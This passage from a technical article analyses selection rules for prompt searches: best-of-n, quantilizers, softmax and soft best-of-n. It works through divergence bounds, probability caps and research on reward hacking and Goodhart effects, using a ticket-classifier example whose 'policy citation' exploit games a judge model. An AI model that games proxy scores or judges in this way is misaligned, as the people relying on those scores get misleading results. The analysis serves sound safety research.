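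Near-duplicates are more common in prompt searches than exact copies. Suppose half of a proposer's drafts tell the classifier to reason step by step, each in slightly different words, and these always outscore the other half. If every text counts as its own configuration, best-of-10 selection has a divergence of almost 1.40 nats. If the engineer treats the ten evaluations as comparing only two kinds of prompt, the divergence is at most 0.69 nats. The rest comes from choosing between wordings, and on a small test set the score differences between wordings may be mostly noise.

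The same is true of the many wordings of the policy-citation trick. If 10% of drafts use one of them and those drafts always outscore the rest, the best of 10 drafts will contain the trick 65% of the time.

Sampling the proposer until it has written n different drafts can break the cap. Suppose a proposer writes the same standard prompt 99.9% of the time and a higher-scoring exploit 0.1% of the time. Ordinary best-of-two returns the exploit about 0.2% of the time. If the software waits for two different drafts, every batch contains the exploit and the rule always picks it, which raises its probability by a factor of 1,000. Deleting copies after a fixed number of draws does no harm in best-of-n, because it doesn't change which draft scores highest.

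### Why no set gains more than a factor of n

Best-of-n selection can raise the probability of any set of configurations by at most a factor of n, and this cap is easier to prove than the KL bound. Let B be any set of configurations, such as all the exploits, and let p(B) be the probability that a single draw is in B. A rule that returns one of n draws can return a member of B only if at least one draw is in B. If the draws are independent, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p(B))ⁿ, which is at most n·p(B).

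The argument does not use the scores, so it covers any way of choosing one draft from the n, including a choice by an adversary. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove such a bound for general selection rules in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*. For best-of-n, Schweisthal and colleagues write the exact factor for a configuration as a sum of n terms, each between 0 and 1. They estimate this factor by drawing extra samples and counting how many score below the configuration. This works even when the model's provider does not reveal output probabilities, though in a prompt search every extra draft needs its own run over the test cases.

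Best-of-n therefore has the same cost guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. In the earlier example, where 1% of drafts were exploits that cost $20,000 each, the bound for the best of 10 is again $2,000. If the exploit always scores highest, the expected cost is $1,912, which is close to the bound.

A 0.1-quantilizer always picks from the top tenth of the base distribution, but best-of-10 picks from below it 35% of the time, because sometimes none of the ten drafts is in the top tenth. In the ticket example, the expected proxy score is 86.3 for best-of-10 and 87.7 for the quantilizer. By Taylor's theorem, no rule with the same cap can have a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

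The order reverses if the two rules have the same KL divergence instead of the same cap. With no ties, a quantilizer has a divergence of ln(1/q) and a win rate of 1 − q/2.

| Rule | Probability cap | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| Quantilizer with the same cap (q = 0.1) | 10 | 2.30 | 95% |
| Quantilizer with the same divergence (q ≈ 0.25) | 4.1 | 1.40 | 87.7% |

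Beirami and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared best-of-n with a rule that keeps drawing until a draft reaches a set score. If a fraction q of drafts reach that score, the rule is a q-quantilizer. At equal divergence, best-of-n had the higher win rate. An engineer mainly worried about rare disasters should instead compare the rules at equal caps, where the quantilizer does better.

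With best-of-n, every extra draft also loosens the cap. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) avoids this with the finite quantilizer described earlier, although it derives the method from a different starting point and does not use the name. If the quantilizer picks from the top N/M of N drafts, its cap stays at M however large N becomes, and the paper shows that its win rate is at least 1 − 1/(2M) − 1/N. Picking from the best five of 50 drafts therefore gives a win rate of at least 93%, compared with at most 90.9% for the best of 10, which has the same cap, but it requires five times as many evaluations.

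### Measures between the average and the maximum

KL divergence describes the average shift and the cap describes the largest one. Rényi divergences fill the range between them. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(s‖p) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ s(c) · [s(c)/p(c)]^(α−1)

A higher order gives more weight to the configurations whose probability has risen most. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that for best-of-n this is at most

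1/(α − 1) · ln[n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)]

The bound approaches ln n − (n − 1)/n as α approaches 1, and ln n, the logarithm of the cap, as α grows without limit.

| n | α → 1 (KL divergence) | α = 2 | α = 10 | α → ∞ (log of the cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 2.06 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 4.35 | 4.61 |

The intermediate orders add little in practice for best-of-n, because its cap is known and easy to use. They are more helpful for comparing best-of-n with a rule whose cap is unknown or very large.

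Mroueh's method also limits total variation, the largest absolute change in the probability of any set. The limit is 25 percentage points for the best of two and about 70 for the best of 10. For common kinds of configuration, this can be more informative than the cap. If half of all drafts include a reviewing call, a cap of two allows that share to reach 100%, but the best of two can raise it to at most 75%.

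Mroueh's proof also allows ties and infinitely many outputs, whereas Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite set of outputs, each with a different score. Mroueh shows that the KL formula is exact when every output has its own score and the scores are spread continuously. Pipeline scores rarely meet these conditions. For example, plain accuracy on 50 tickets can take only 51 values.

### Which assumptions real searches break

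The derivation assumes that the n drafts are independent and come from the same base distribution, that n is fixed in advance, and that one score ranks all the drafts. A script meets all four conditions if it sends the same request to the proposer ten times, scores the ten drafts on the same tickets and keeps the best. Many pipeline searches violate at least one condition, and some violations matter much more than others.

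Changing the score during the search affects the bounds least. Suppose an engineer notices that the policy-citation prompt is winning, corrects the judge model's rubric and rescores the same ten drafts. The final choice is still one of ten independent draws, so the cap is still 10. The KL bound also holds, because no rule that returns one of n independent draws can concentrate probability more than best-of-n does when there are no ties. Only the exact selection probabilities change. If the engineer also requests ten new drafts, the cap rises to 20.

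Engineers often stop a search once a score looks good enough, so n is not fixed. If the search is limited to 50 independent drafts, the cap is at most 50 no matter when the search stops. Without a limit, the cap depends on how rare a good enough score is. A target that only one draft in 5,000 reaches gives a cap of 5,000, and the engineer may not know the target is that demanding. Choosing n at random before the search starts is a separate case, related to softmax selection.

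Drafts are not independent when the proposer writes several in one reply, or sees earlier ones and tries not to repeat them. Suppose 10% of drafts are exploits, and a request for ten varied drafts always produces exactly one. Hard selection then returns the exploit every time, compared with 65% of the time for ten independent drafts. The cap of 10 still holds, because the proof requires only that each draft individually follow the base distribution. The KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which exceeds the formula's 1.40.

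Part of the guarantee still holds for MIPROv2. The combinations it tries depend on earlier scores, so they are not independent draws, but the instruction in any one prompt must come from the pool MIPROv2 wrote at the start. If that pool holds ten instructions, no kind of instruction can become more than ten times as likely in that prompt, however the search chooses. The limit is much weaker for a harmful effect that needs a particular combination of three prompts, because three pools of ten allow 1,000 combinations. Similarly, Beirami and colleagues describe a bound on the divergence that grows in proportion to the number of blocks when a model picks the best of n continuations for each block of a text in turn.

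The most serious failure is that GEPA breaks the assumption of a fixed base distribution, since a trick that scored well is likely to reappear in later drafts. The number of drafts also depends on the scores, because a draft that fails its small batch uses less of the budget than one that goes on to full validation. If the number of drafts has an upper limit, a weaker bound still holds, in which the probability of returning an exploit is at most the sum of each draft's chance of being one. If that chance is 1% in the first round but averages 15% over ten rounds, the sum is 150%, so the bound is uninformative.

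## Softmax selection and the choice of temperature

Quantilizers and best-of-n use only the order of the scores, so a lead of one point counts for as much as a lead of twenty. Softmax selection also uses the size of the lead. It multiplies each configuration's base probability by the exponential of its score divided by a temperature T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If r(c) is the proxy score of configuration c, its probability after selection is

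s(c) = p(c) · e^(r(c)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ p(c) · e^(r(c)/T)

This is the exponentially tilted distribution, or tilted distribution for short. The temperature T has the same units as the score. If two configurations have equal base probabilities and one scores T points higher, that one is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be selected.

### Why the exponential form is optimal

Suppose an engineer wants a high expected score but also wants to stay close to what the proposer would write anyway, and so deducts T points for every nat of KL divergence. The goal is to maximize

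Σ s(c) · r(c) − T · KL(s‖p)

Let s* be the tilted distribution. Taking logarithms in its definition gives r(c) = T · ln[s*(c)/p(c)] + T · ln Z. Substituting this for r(c) turns the goal into

T · ln Z − T · KL(s‖s*)

The first term does not depend on the selection rule. The second is never positive and is zero only when s equals s*, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, derive the same distribution by setting a fixed limit on the divergence instead of penalizing it. The temperature is then the value at which the divergence equals the limit. They also show that the divergence never falls as the temperature is lowered.

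The table applies the formula to the ticket classifier. The last column is for soft best-of-n, a practical approximation explained below.

| Configuration | Base probability | Proxy score | Tilted, T = 10 | Tilted, T = 5 | Tilted, T = 2 | Soft best-of-10, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy citation in every explanation (exploit) | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Detailed instructions with solved examples | 0.04 | 88 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
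| Detailed instructions only | 0.10 | 86 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Short instructions with a reviewing call | 0.05 | 86 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Everything else | 0.80 | 75 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.36 |

As the temperature rises, the tilted distribution approaches the base distribution. Lowering the temperature towards zero moves all the probability to the top-scoring configuration, however rare it is.

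The softmax rule is optimal for KL divergence but not safe against rare exploits. At a temperature of about 4.2, the tilted distribution has the same divergence as ordinary best-of-10 (1.20 nats) and a slightly higher expected score (86.7 against 86.3). But it selects the exploit 24% of the time, compared with 10% for best-of-10, because the exploit has the highest score and exponential weighting therefore increases its probability the most.

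### Soft best-of-n

An engineer cannot sample from the tilted distribution directly, because Z depends on the score of everything the proposer might write. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced an approximation that needs only a batch of drafts:

1. Draw n configurations independently from the base distribution.
2. Score each one.
3. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T).

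At a temperature near zero, softmax selection is best-of-n. At a very high temperature, it picks among the n drafts with equal probability, which is equivalent to generating only one draft. If n grows while the temperature stays fixed, the result approaches the tilted distribution.

The third step does not use the base probabilities because common configurations already appear more often in the batch. Deleting duplicates would undo this. If a batch holds nine copies of an honest prompt and one exploit, a very high temperature gives the exploit a 10% chance of being selected, but deleting the duplicates raises that chance to 50%.

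Verdun and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n is at most ln(1 + v²/n). Here v is the standard deviation of e^(score/T) among the proposer's drafts, divided by its mean. If all scores lie within a range R, the divergence is also at most

(1/n) · sinh²(R/(2T))

Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the second grows very quickly as the temperature falls. The scores in the ticket example have a range of 20 points. With 24 drafts, roughly what the DSPy tutorial's budget would cover, the second bound is 0.06 nats at T = 10, 0.55 at T = 5 and 229 at T = 2, which is too large to be meaningful. A related formula in the paper gives a minimum temperature for a chosen accuracy. With 24 drafts, a temperature of about 8.5 points is enough to come within 0.1 nats of the tilted distribution.

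A small example contradicts Verdun and colleagues' claim that no rate faster than 1/n is possible in general. Suppose a proposer writes two configurations equally often, and e^(score/T) is three times as large for the better one. The tilted distribution selects the better one 75% of the time, and soft best-of-10 selects it 73%. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.001 nats, while the first bound allows 0.025. As n grows, the gap between the two percentages shrinks like 1/n, so the divergence shrinks like 1/n². The upper bounds are valid but can be very loose.

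Soft best-of-n is no less safe for falling short of the tilted distribution. Phan and colleagues proved that, at the same temperature, it never diverges more from the base distribution than the tilted distribution does. In the ticket example at T = 5, soft best-of-10 has a divergence of 0.47 nats and a 7% probability of selecting the exploit, compared with 0.85 nats and 17% for the tilted distribution.

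### A cap set by both the batch size and the temperature

Soft best-of-n also caps the probability of returning any one draft. It returns a given draft with probability equal to that draft's e^(score/T) divided by the sum of e^(score/T) over all n drafts. If all scores lie within a range of width R, each of the other n − 1 drafts contributes at least e^(−R/T) times as much to the sum as the given draft. The probability of returning the given draft is therefore at most 1/(1 + (n − 1) · e^(−R/T)). Phan and colleagues use this limit in one of their proofs.

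As with the finite quantilizer, multiplying this limit by the number of drafts gives the cap, which rearranges to

n · e^(R/T) / (n − 1 + e^(R/T))

This is at most n, because the fraction e^(R/T)/(n − 1 + e^(R/T)) is at most 1. It is also at most e^(R/T), because n/(n − 1 + e^(R/T)) is at most 1. The table shows the cap for a range of 20 points.

| Temperature | n = 10 | n = 100 | Limit as n grows |
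|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 36 | 55 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 99.6 | 22,026 |

With best-of-n, each extra draft loosens the cap by the same amount. With soft best-of-n at a high temperature, even a large batch barely loosens it. At a low temperature, nearly all the protection comes from limiting the batch size.

The second limit is useful only when the range of scores is narrow relative to the temperature. Accuracy can run from 0 to 100, and with R = 100 and T = 5, e^(R/T) is about 485 million. An engineer can restore a useful limit by clipping the scores before selection, for example by counting scores below 75 as 75 and scores above 95 as 95.

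Scores such as money saved or speed gained may have no upper limit, in which case no finite R exists. Suppose a timing bug gives one draft in 1,000 a lead of 200 points over every other draft. At T = 10, the tilted distribution selects that draft almost every time, so its probability rises by a factor of nearly 1,000. A larger lead would have the same effect at a higher temperature. Soft best-of-10 still selects the draft at most 1% of the time, because soft best-of-n raises a draft's probability by at most a factor of n, whatever the scores are.

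The tilted distribution also may not exist. If the proposer's scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 points, Z is infinite at any temperature of 5 or below. Replacing each score with its percentile among the proposer's drafts avoids both problems, since percentiles lie between 0 and 1. The exploit still ranks first, but the size of its lead no longer affects its probability of being selected.

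### Estimating the divergence from the scores

As with any cap, the logarithm of this cap also bounds the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives this bound. It depends only on n, R and T, so it does not account for how often the proposer writes high-scoring configurations. For the ticket classifier with n = 10 and T = 5, the bound is 2.15 nats, more than four times the true divergence of 0.47 nats.

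Phan and colleagues published a tighter bound in October 2026. Let w₁ to wₙ be the probabilities with which soft best-of-n would pick each draft in a batch. The estimate for that batch is

D = Σ wᵢ · ln(n · wᵢ)

Averaged over many batches, D is never below the true divergence of soft best-of-n. The average is also less than the tilted distribution's divergence plus ln 2 (0.69 nats). The proof requires only that the tilted distribution exists and has a finite divergence, so the scores can be unbounded. In the paper's numerical searches, the average was never more than 0.15 nats above the tilted distribution's divergence.

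Suppose a batch of ten ticket prompts has one score of 88, two of 86 and seven of 75. At T = 5, the rule picks the first with probability 0.35, each of the next two with probability 0.23 and each of the rest with probability 0.03, which gives D = 0.59 nats. Computing D requires no evaluations beyond those used for the selection.

However, one batch gives only a rough estimate. In the paper's simulations, an average over 16 batches was a reliable upper bound, and an average over 64 was very close to the true expectation. In a prompt search, 16 batches of 24 would mean scoring 384 configurations. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 drafts would probably be missing from most of those batches, so the estimate can't replace the cap.

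### When stronger selection starts to lower quality

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how far an engineer can strengthen selection before true quality starts to fall. Beyond this point, which they call the hacking threshold, the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising.

In one example, true quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is a configuration's percentile on the proxy. Quality peaks at about the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. If the maximum quality is scaled to 1, the expected quality of best-of-n rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80.

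Their main theorem says that true quality either moves in one direction as selection strengthens or turns exactly once. It has three conditions:

- Stronger selection always shifts the odds towards higher proxy scores.
- The rate at which a configuration's log probability changes with the strength of selection must itself increase with the proxy score.
- True quality is bounded.

Best-of-n and the tilted distribution both meet the first two conditions, but Khalaf and colleagues note that the guarantee does not extend to soft best-of-n.

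Khalaf and colleagues call the result the inevitability of reward hacking, which overstates it. The result allows four patterns, depending on whether true quality rises or falls with the proxy at the bottom and top of the scale. Quality may improve throughout, decline from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the last pattern reward grokking.

The theorem also needs an unstated condition. Suppose a proposer's drafts fall into four bands by proxy score. The bottom 50% are bad, the next 48% are good, the next 1.99% are exploits, and the top 0.01% are excellent prompts whose high scores are accurate. Best-of-n returns a good or excellent prompt 48% of the time at n = 1, 87% at n = 5, 14% at n = 100, and almost always at n = 100,000. Quality therefore rises, falls and rises again as n grows, even though all the stated conditions hold. The proof misses this because it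 applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of selection.

For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if true quality, plotted against the proxy percentile, changes direction at most once. An engineer who sees quality fall at n = 20 can assume it will keep falling only if configurations that exploit the proxy dominate the highest scores and no better configurations score above them.

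### Best-of-Poisson and tuning the strength

Soft best-of-n requires choosing both n and T. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has a single setting, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, generates that many drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one. With μ = 9, it generates 10 drafts on average, and between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time.

For scores converted to percentiles, best-of-n with a randomized n comes very close to the tilted distribution. At equal expected percentiles, the two rules' divergences from the base distribution differ by at most 0.007 nats. Each possible n has a cap of n, so the overall cap is simply the average number of drafts, μ + 1. At μ = 9, the divergence is 1.32 nats and the win rate is 90.1%, compared with 1.40 nats and 90.9% for ordinary best-of-10. The software must draw n before it reads any scores.

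Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to find the hacking threshold. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the setting at which the slope of expected true quality is zero. For soft best-of-n, this setting is the temperature at which the covariance between true quality and proxy percentile within a batch, with each draft weighted by its chance of selection, averages zero across batches. While this average is positive, lowering the temperature raises expected true quality. For soft best-of-n, the calculation is numerically unstable and there may be more than one turning point.

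HedgeTune therefore needs a second measure of quality that does not share the proxy's flaws. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger but more expensive model as a judge. For the ticket classifier, staff could check the routing by hand. The sample must also contain the exploits that matter. A trick that appears in one draft in 1,000 has a 95% chance of being absent from 50 audited drafts, and HedgeTune would then tune the setting without accounting for it.

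Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods in two experiments. In the first, a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model scored them. The researchers treated these scores as the true quality and built a faulty proxy by reversing the relationship between proxy and true quality for the top 5% to 20% of summaries. As n grew, true quality under best-of-n rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at the tuned temperature raised expected quality by 10% over best-of-n from about n = 50.

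The second experiment used proxy models whose flaws arose in training. A model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores, and the much smaller proxies were trained on its choices between pairs of answers. Khalaf and colleagues varied the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pairs and, in half the conditions, added random label errors to 25% of the pairs. They then applied each proxy to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each.

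Label errors and smaller training sets made hacking more pronounced. Where hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a suitable temperature reached the peak quality of best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n grew. With some proxies, quality fell from the start, so the best setting was no selection. With others, quality fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n. The same family of proxies produced several of the four patterns, so it is risky to reuse a temperature from another search.

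### Soft selection in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) studied robot control and measured actual outcomes instead of a second model's scores. At each decision, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. The robot carried out the chosen movement in an accurate simulation, but the scoring simulator had one of three deliberate errors: it misjudged object positions by about 10 cm, made the arm respond too weakly to commands, or made it respond too strongly.

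Khattar and colleagues ran 60 tasks ten times each. They compared the usual rule, which takes the top score, with soft selection at four temperatures, all at n = 75. They set each temperature as a fraction or multiple of the typical spread of scores within a batch. The table shows the soft settings they single out. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Top score: safe completion | Top score: violations | Soft selection: temperature | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: violations |
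|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 1/2 of spread | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 1/16 of spread | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 1/8 of spread | 52.2% | 7.2% |

With no selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. Choosing the candidate that an accurate simulator scored highest raised safe completion to 49.8% and lowered rule violations to 4.5%. The highest temperature tested, twice the spread, lost most of the benefit of selection. No single temperature was best for both safe completion and violations under every type of error.

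These gains are modest and uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a gain of about four points in safe completion is only about 1.5 standard errors. The table also shows favourable settings chosen from four, which introduces its own winner's curse.

Randomizing among high-scoring candidates cannot remove errors that many of them share. In a separate analysis, Khattar and colleagues discarded every movement that the faulty simulator predicted would be unsafe. With errors in object positions, the number of decisions that chose an unsafe movement rose from 95 to 161 as n increased from 5 to 75. They also tried reweighting the safety and progress scores, using accurate scores from saved decisions. Under soft selection, this helped slightly when the arm responded too strongly, but safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly. Other methods address the same problem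 by lowering a candidate's score when the estimate is uncertain.

### Random parents, but often a hard final choice

Several pipeline searches already use score-weighted random choice, but to decide which configuration to rewrite next. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, describe a search over pipelines written as code. In each round it forms a shortlist of the best pipelines so far plus the original one, picks a parent from it, and asks a language model to modify that parent. With m pipelines on the shortlist, the probability of picking pipeline i is

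0.2 · (1/m) + 0.8 · e^(0.4·rᵢ) / Σ e^(0.4·rⱼ)

The first term guarantees every pipeline on the shortlist a chance of selection. The second is softmax selection at a temperature of 1/0.4, or 2.5. The effect of that temperature depends on the units of the score. For a shortlist with scores of 86, 84, 80 and 70, the probabilities are 57%, 28%, 10% and 5% if the software records scores as percentages. If it records them as fractions between 0 and 1, all four probabilities are between 24% and 26%.

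AFlow records the pipeline with the best validation score and returns it at the end, so its final choice is not random. It runs each candidate five times on the validation set, which reduces random error in the scores but does not correct a flaw in the metric.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a different rule for a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of all working versions. It chooses a version to modify with probability roughly proportional to the version's benchmark score and inversely proportional to the number of working versions already made directly from it. Every version keeps some chance of being chosen, so the search can return to a neglected line. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents, and a search that always modified the latest version did worse.

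The main results again come from the best agent in the archive. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, it scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored 14.0% and 14.2%, so the smaller set was not noticeably easier. The agent improved, but the search score overstated the gain, as expected from the winner's curse.

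Related systems vary the choice of parent:

- *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reuses AFlow's mixture, with the top three pipelines and the original.
- *AutoSynth* (2025), a search for pipelines that generate training data, picks among the top three in direct proportion to their scores. Scores of 86, 84 and 80 would give probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%, which is close to an even draw.
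- *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps the weighting by score and number of working children. The system could in principle rewrite this rule too, but the main experiments keep it fixed.

None of these rules caps the probability that an exploit is deployed. They help a search explore more widely, which may turn up an exploit that a narrower search would have missed. If the last step then picks the top scorer, it will pick the exploit, no matter how soft the selection of parents was. Applying softmax selection to the final archive would give lower scorers a chance, but the cap derived above would still not hold relative to the original proposer, because the archive's later members descend from configurations that the search already favoured for their scores.

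## What a bound on divergence guarantees about quality and harm

A probability cap and a bound on KL divergence both limit how far selection moves from the proposer's usual output. But the engineer cares about how much harm the deployed pipeline may do and how far its score overstates its quality. A cap limits harm without further assumptions, while a bound on KL divergence limits only some kinds of error, and only under extra conditions.

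### Harm and score error

The quantilizer's cost guarantee applies to any rule with a cap of k. Such a rule can raise the expected cost of a harm at most k-fold. A divergence bound allows a much larger increase when the harm is rare and severe. Suppose one draft in a million leaks customer records, at a cost of $20 million, so that an unselected draft costs $20 on average. With a cap of 10, the expected cost is at most $200. A rule known only to have a divergence of 1.40 nats, the formula's value for best-of-10, could select such a draft 13% of the time, at an expected cost of about $2.6 million. Best-of-10 itself cannot select it that often, because it also has a cap of 10.

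KL divergence does limit score error when the error has a known range. Define the error as the proxy score minus true quality, and suppose it always lies in an interval of width M. Wahi shows that selection can then change the expected error by at most

M · √(KL/2)

If a quantity's values span a range of at most M, changing the distribution moves its average by at most M times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2), so the average moves by at most M√(KL/2).

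Suppose a judge model overstates quality by anything from 0 to 20 points. For best-of-10, the bound on the change in average overstatement is 20 × √0.70, or 16.7 points, which is weak because the range alone limits the change to 20. At 2 nats the bound equals the full range M and adds nothing, and the formula for best-of-n divergence passes 2 nats at n = 20. Using Mroueh's limit on total variation for best-of-n instead of Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound. That limit is about 70 percentage points for best-of-10, so the bound falls to 13.9 points.

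The cap gives a much tighter limit than total variation when errors are rare. If the judge overstates 1% of drafts by 20 points and scores the rest accurately, the average error is 0.2 points before selection, and a cap of 10 limits it to 2 points afterward. Total variation can give the tighter limit when errors are common, as it did for common kinds of configuration under best-of-two.

The error can be unbounded as long as large errors are rare enough. Mroueh proved that if scores under the base distribution have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, selection raises the expected score by at most σ · √(2 · KL). The same argument applies to the error, so with a standard deviation of 2 points and a divergence of 1.40 nats, selection raises the expected error by at most 3.3 points. Taking the best of ten draws from a normal distribution with the same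 standard deviation raises the average by 3.1 points, so this bound can be fairly tight.

### When extreme scores are too common

No such bound exists for heavier tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models trained on human feedback, where developers often penalize KL divergence from the original model. Its main theorem concerns probability distributions in general, so it also covers selection among configurations.

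A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. They construct it by raising the total probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, while keeping the relative odds on each side of the threshold the same. Scores above t then contribute at least c to the average, so the average rises by about c or more. The divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the original probability of a score above t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

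Suppose the score is money saved, and the probability that it exceeds x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. The average score is then 2. The table applies the construction with c = 100.

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it: before, after | Average score after | KL divergence (nats) | Probability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million, 10% | 202 | 1.06 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million, 1% | 202 | 0.13 | 1 million |
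| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion, 0.01% | 202 | 0.002 | 100 million |

The average rises a hundredfold in every row, while the divergence falls almost to zero. If the huge savings come from an accounting bug, true quality barely changes, because in the last row the rule selects the same configurations as before 99.99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the proxy score is very high but true quality is no higher than under the base distribution. They proved that it cannot happen when the score is light-tailed, because a small divergence then allows only a small rise in the average.

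A cap rules out the table's distributions directly. With a cap of 10, the highest possible average score in this example is 6.3, which the 0.1-quantilizer achieves.

The cap limits the harm at any given q, but a quantilizer can still become useless if q is too small. Kwa and colleagues analysed a rule that draws at random from everything above a score threshold, which is what a quantilizer does when there are no ties. They assumed that the error in the score is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the threshold rises, the average true quality of the selected drafts then returns to the base average, because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error and is therefore no evidence of quality.

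To see whether real scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used two reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. Using the highest-reward sequence from that search 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

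Accuracy on a test set lies between 0 and 100, so it cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The problem is more plausible for open-ended scores such as speed gained or money saved. Clipping these scores prevents the problem but can introduce another error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, clipping a stock-trading agent's profits would give a ruinous loss the same score as a large one. Their theorem shows only that bad distributions with a small divergence exist, not that a particular search will find one.

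### When the error depends on quality

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise found that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimizing a measure too far is useless or harmful. The analysis assumed that errors are independent of quality, which is probably false for judge models. For example, a judge biased toward long explanations may overrate the prompts that make the correct label hard to find.

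Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. In their first case, quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among drafts whose score exceeds a high threshold m, measured from the average, expected true quality is about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With no covariance, this is the fraction v/(v + e) that Hu and Tang used for random error. True quality rises with the threshold if quality varies more than the error does. Otherwise, true quality can fall even though both quality and error have light tails. If a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the fraction is −1/6, so each extra point of proxy score lowers true quality by a sixth of a point.

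In their second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger for worse configurations. Expected quality then falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, whereas in Kwa and colleagues' independent case it returned only to the base average. The fall is also faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case suggests. With the scale set to 1, expected quality above a threshold m is about 1/m² if the error's tail shrinks like 1/x³, and about 1/m³ if it shrinks like 1/x⁴.

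Unbiased scores are not enough either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the score is exact for unusually good or bad items, but has large, unbiased normal errors for items within one unit of the average. The highest scores then belong to these middling items. They put the limiting quality at zero, but it should be 1, because the better middling items are more likely to reach an extreme score. Their point still holds, since quality levels off instead of growing without limit.

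Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, showed that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1, instead of KL divergence, restores a guarantee. Their theorem covers scores whose chance of exceeding x shrinks at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. Under a fixed Rényi limit, the average score can rise by only a finite amount. For best-of-n, the rise grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), so best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. The power-law tail in the table above is too heavy for this theorem, but a cap still works there because it needs only a finite average.

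Zhang and colleagues also found that common open reward models look light-tailed. To test the theory in training, they had to create heavy tails by raising scores to powers of up to 10. The relationship between the proxy and a stronger reward model used as the reference was then unstable under KL penalties and smoother under higher-order penalties.

### Which rule is best under which limit

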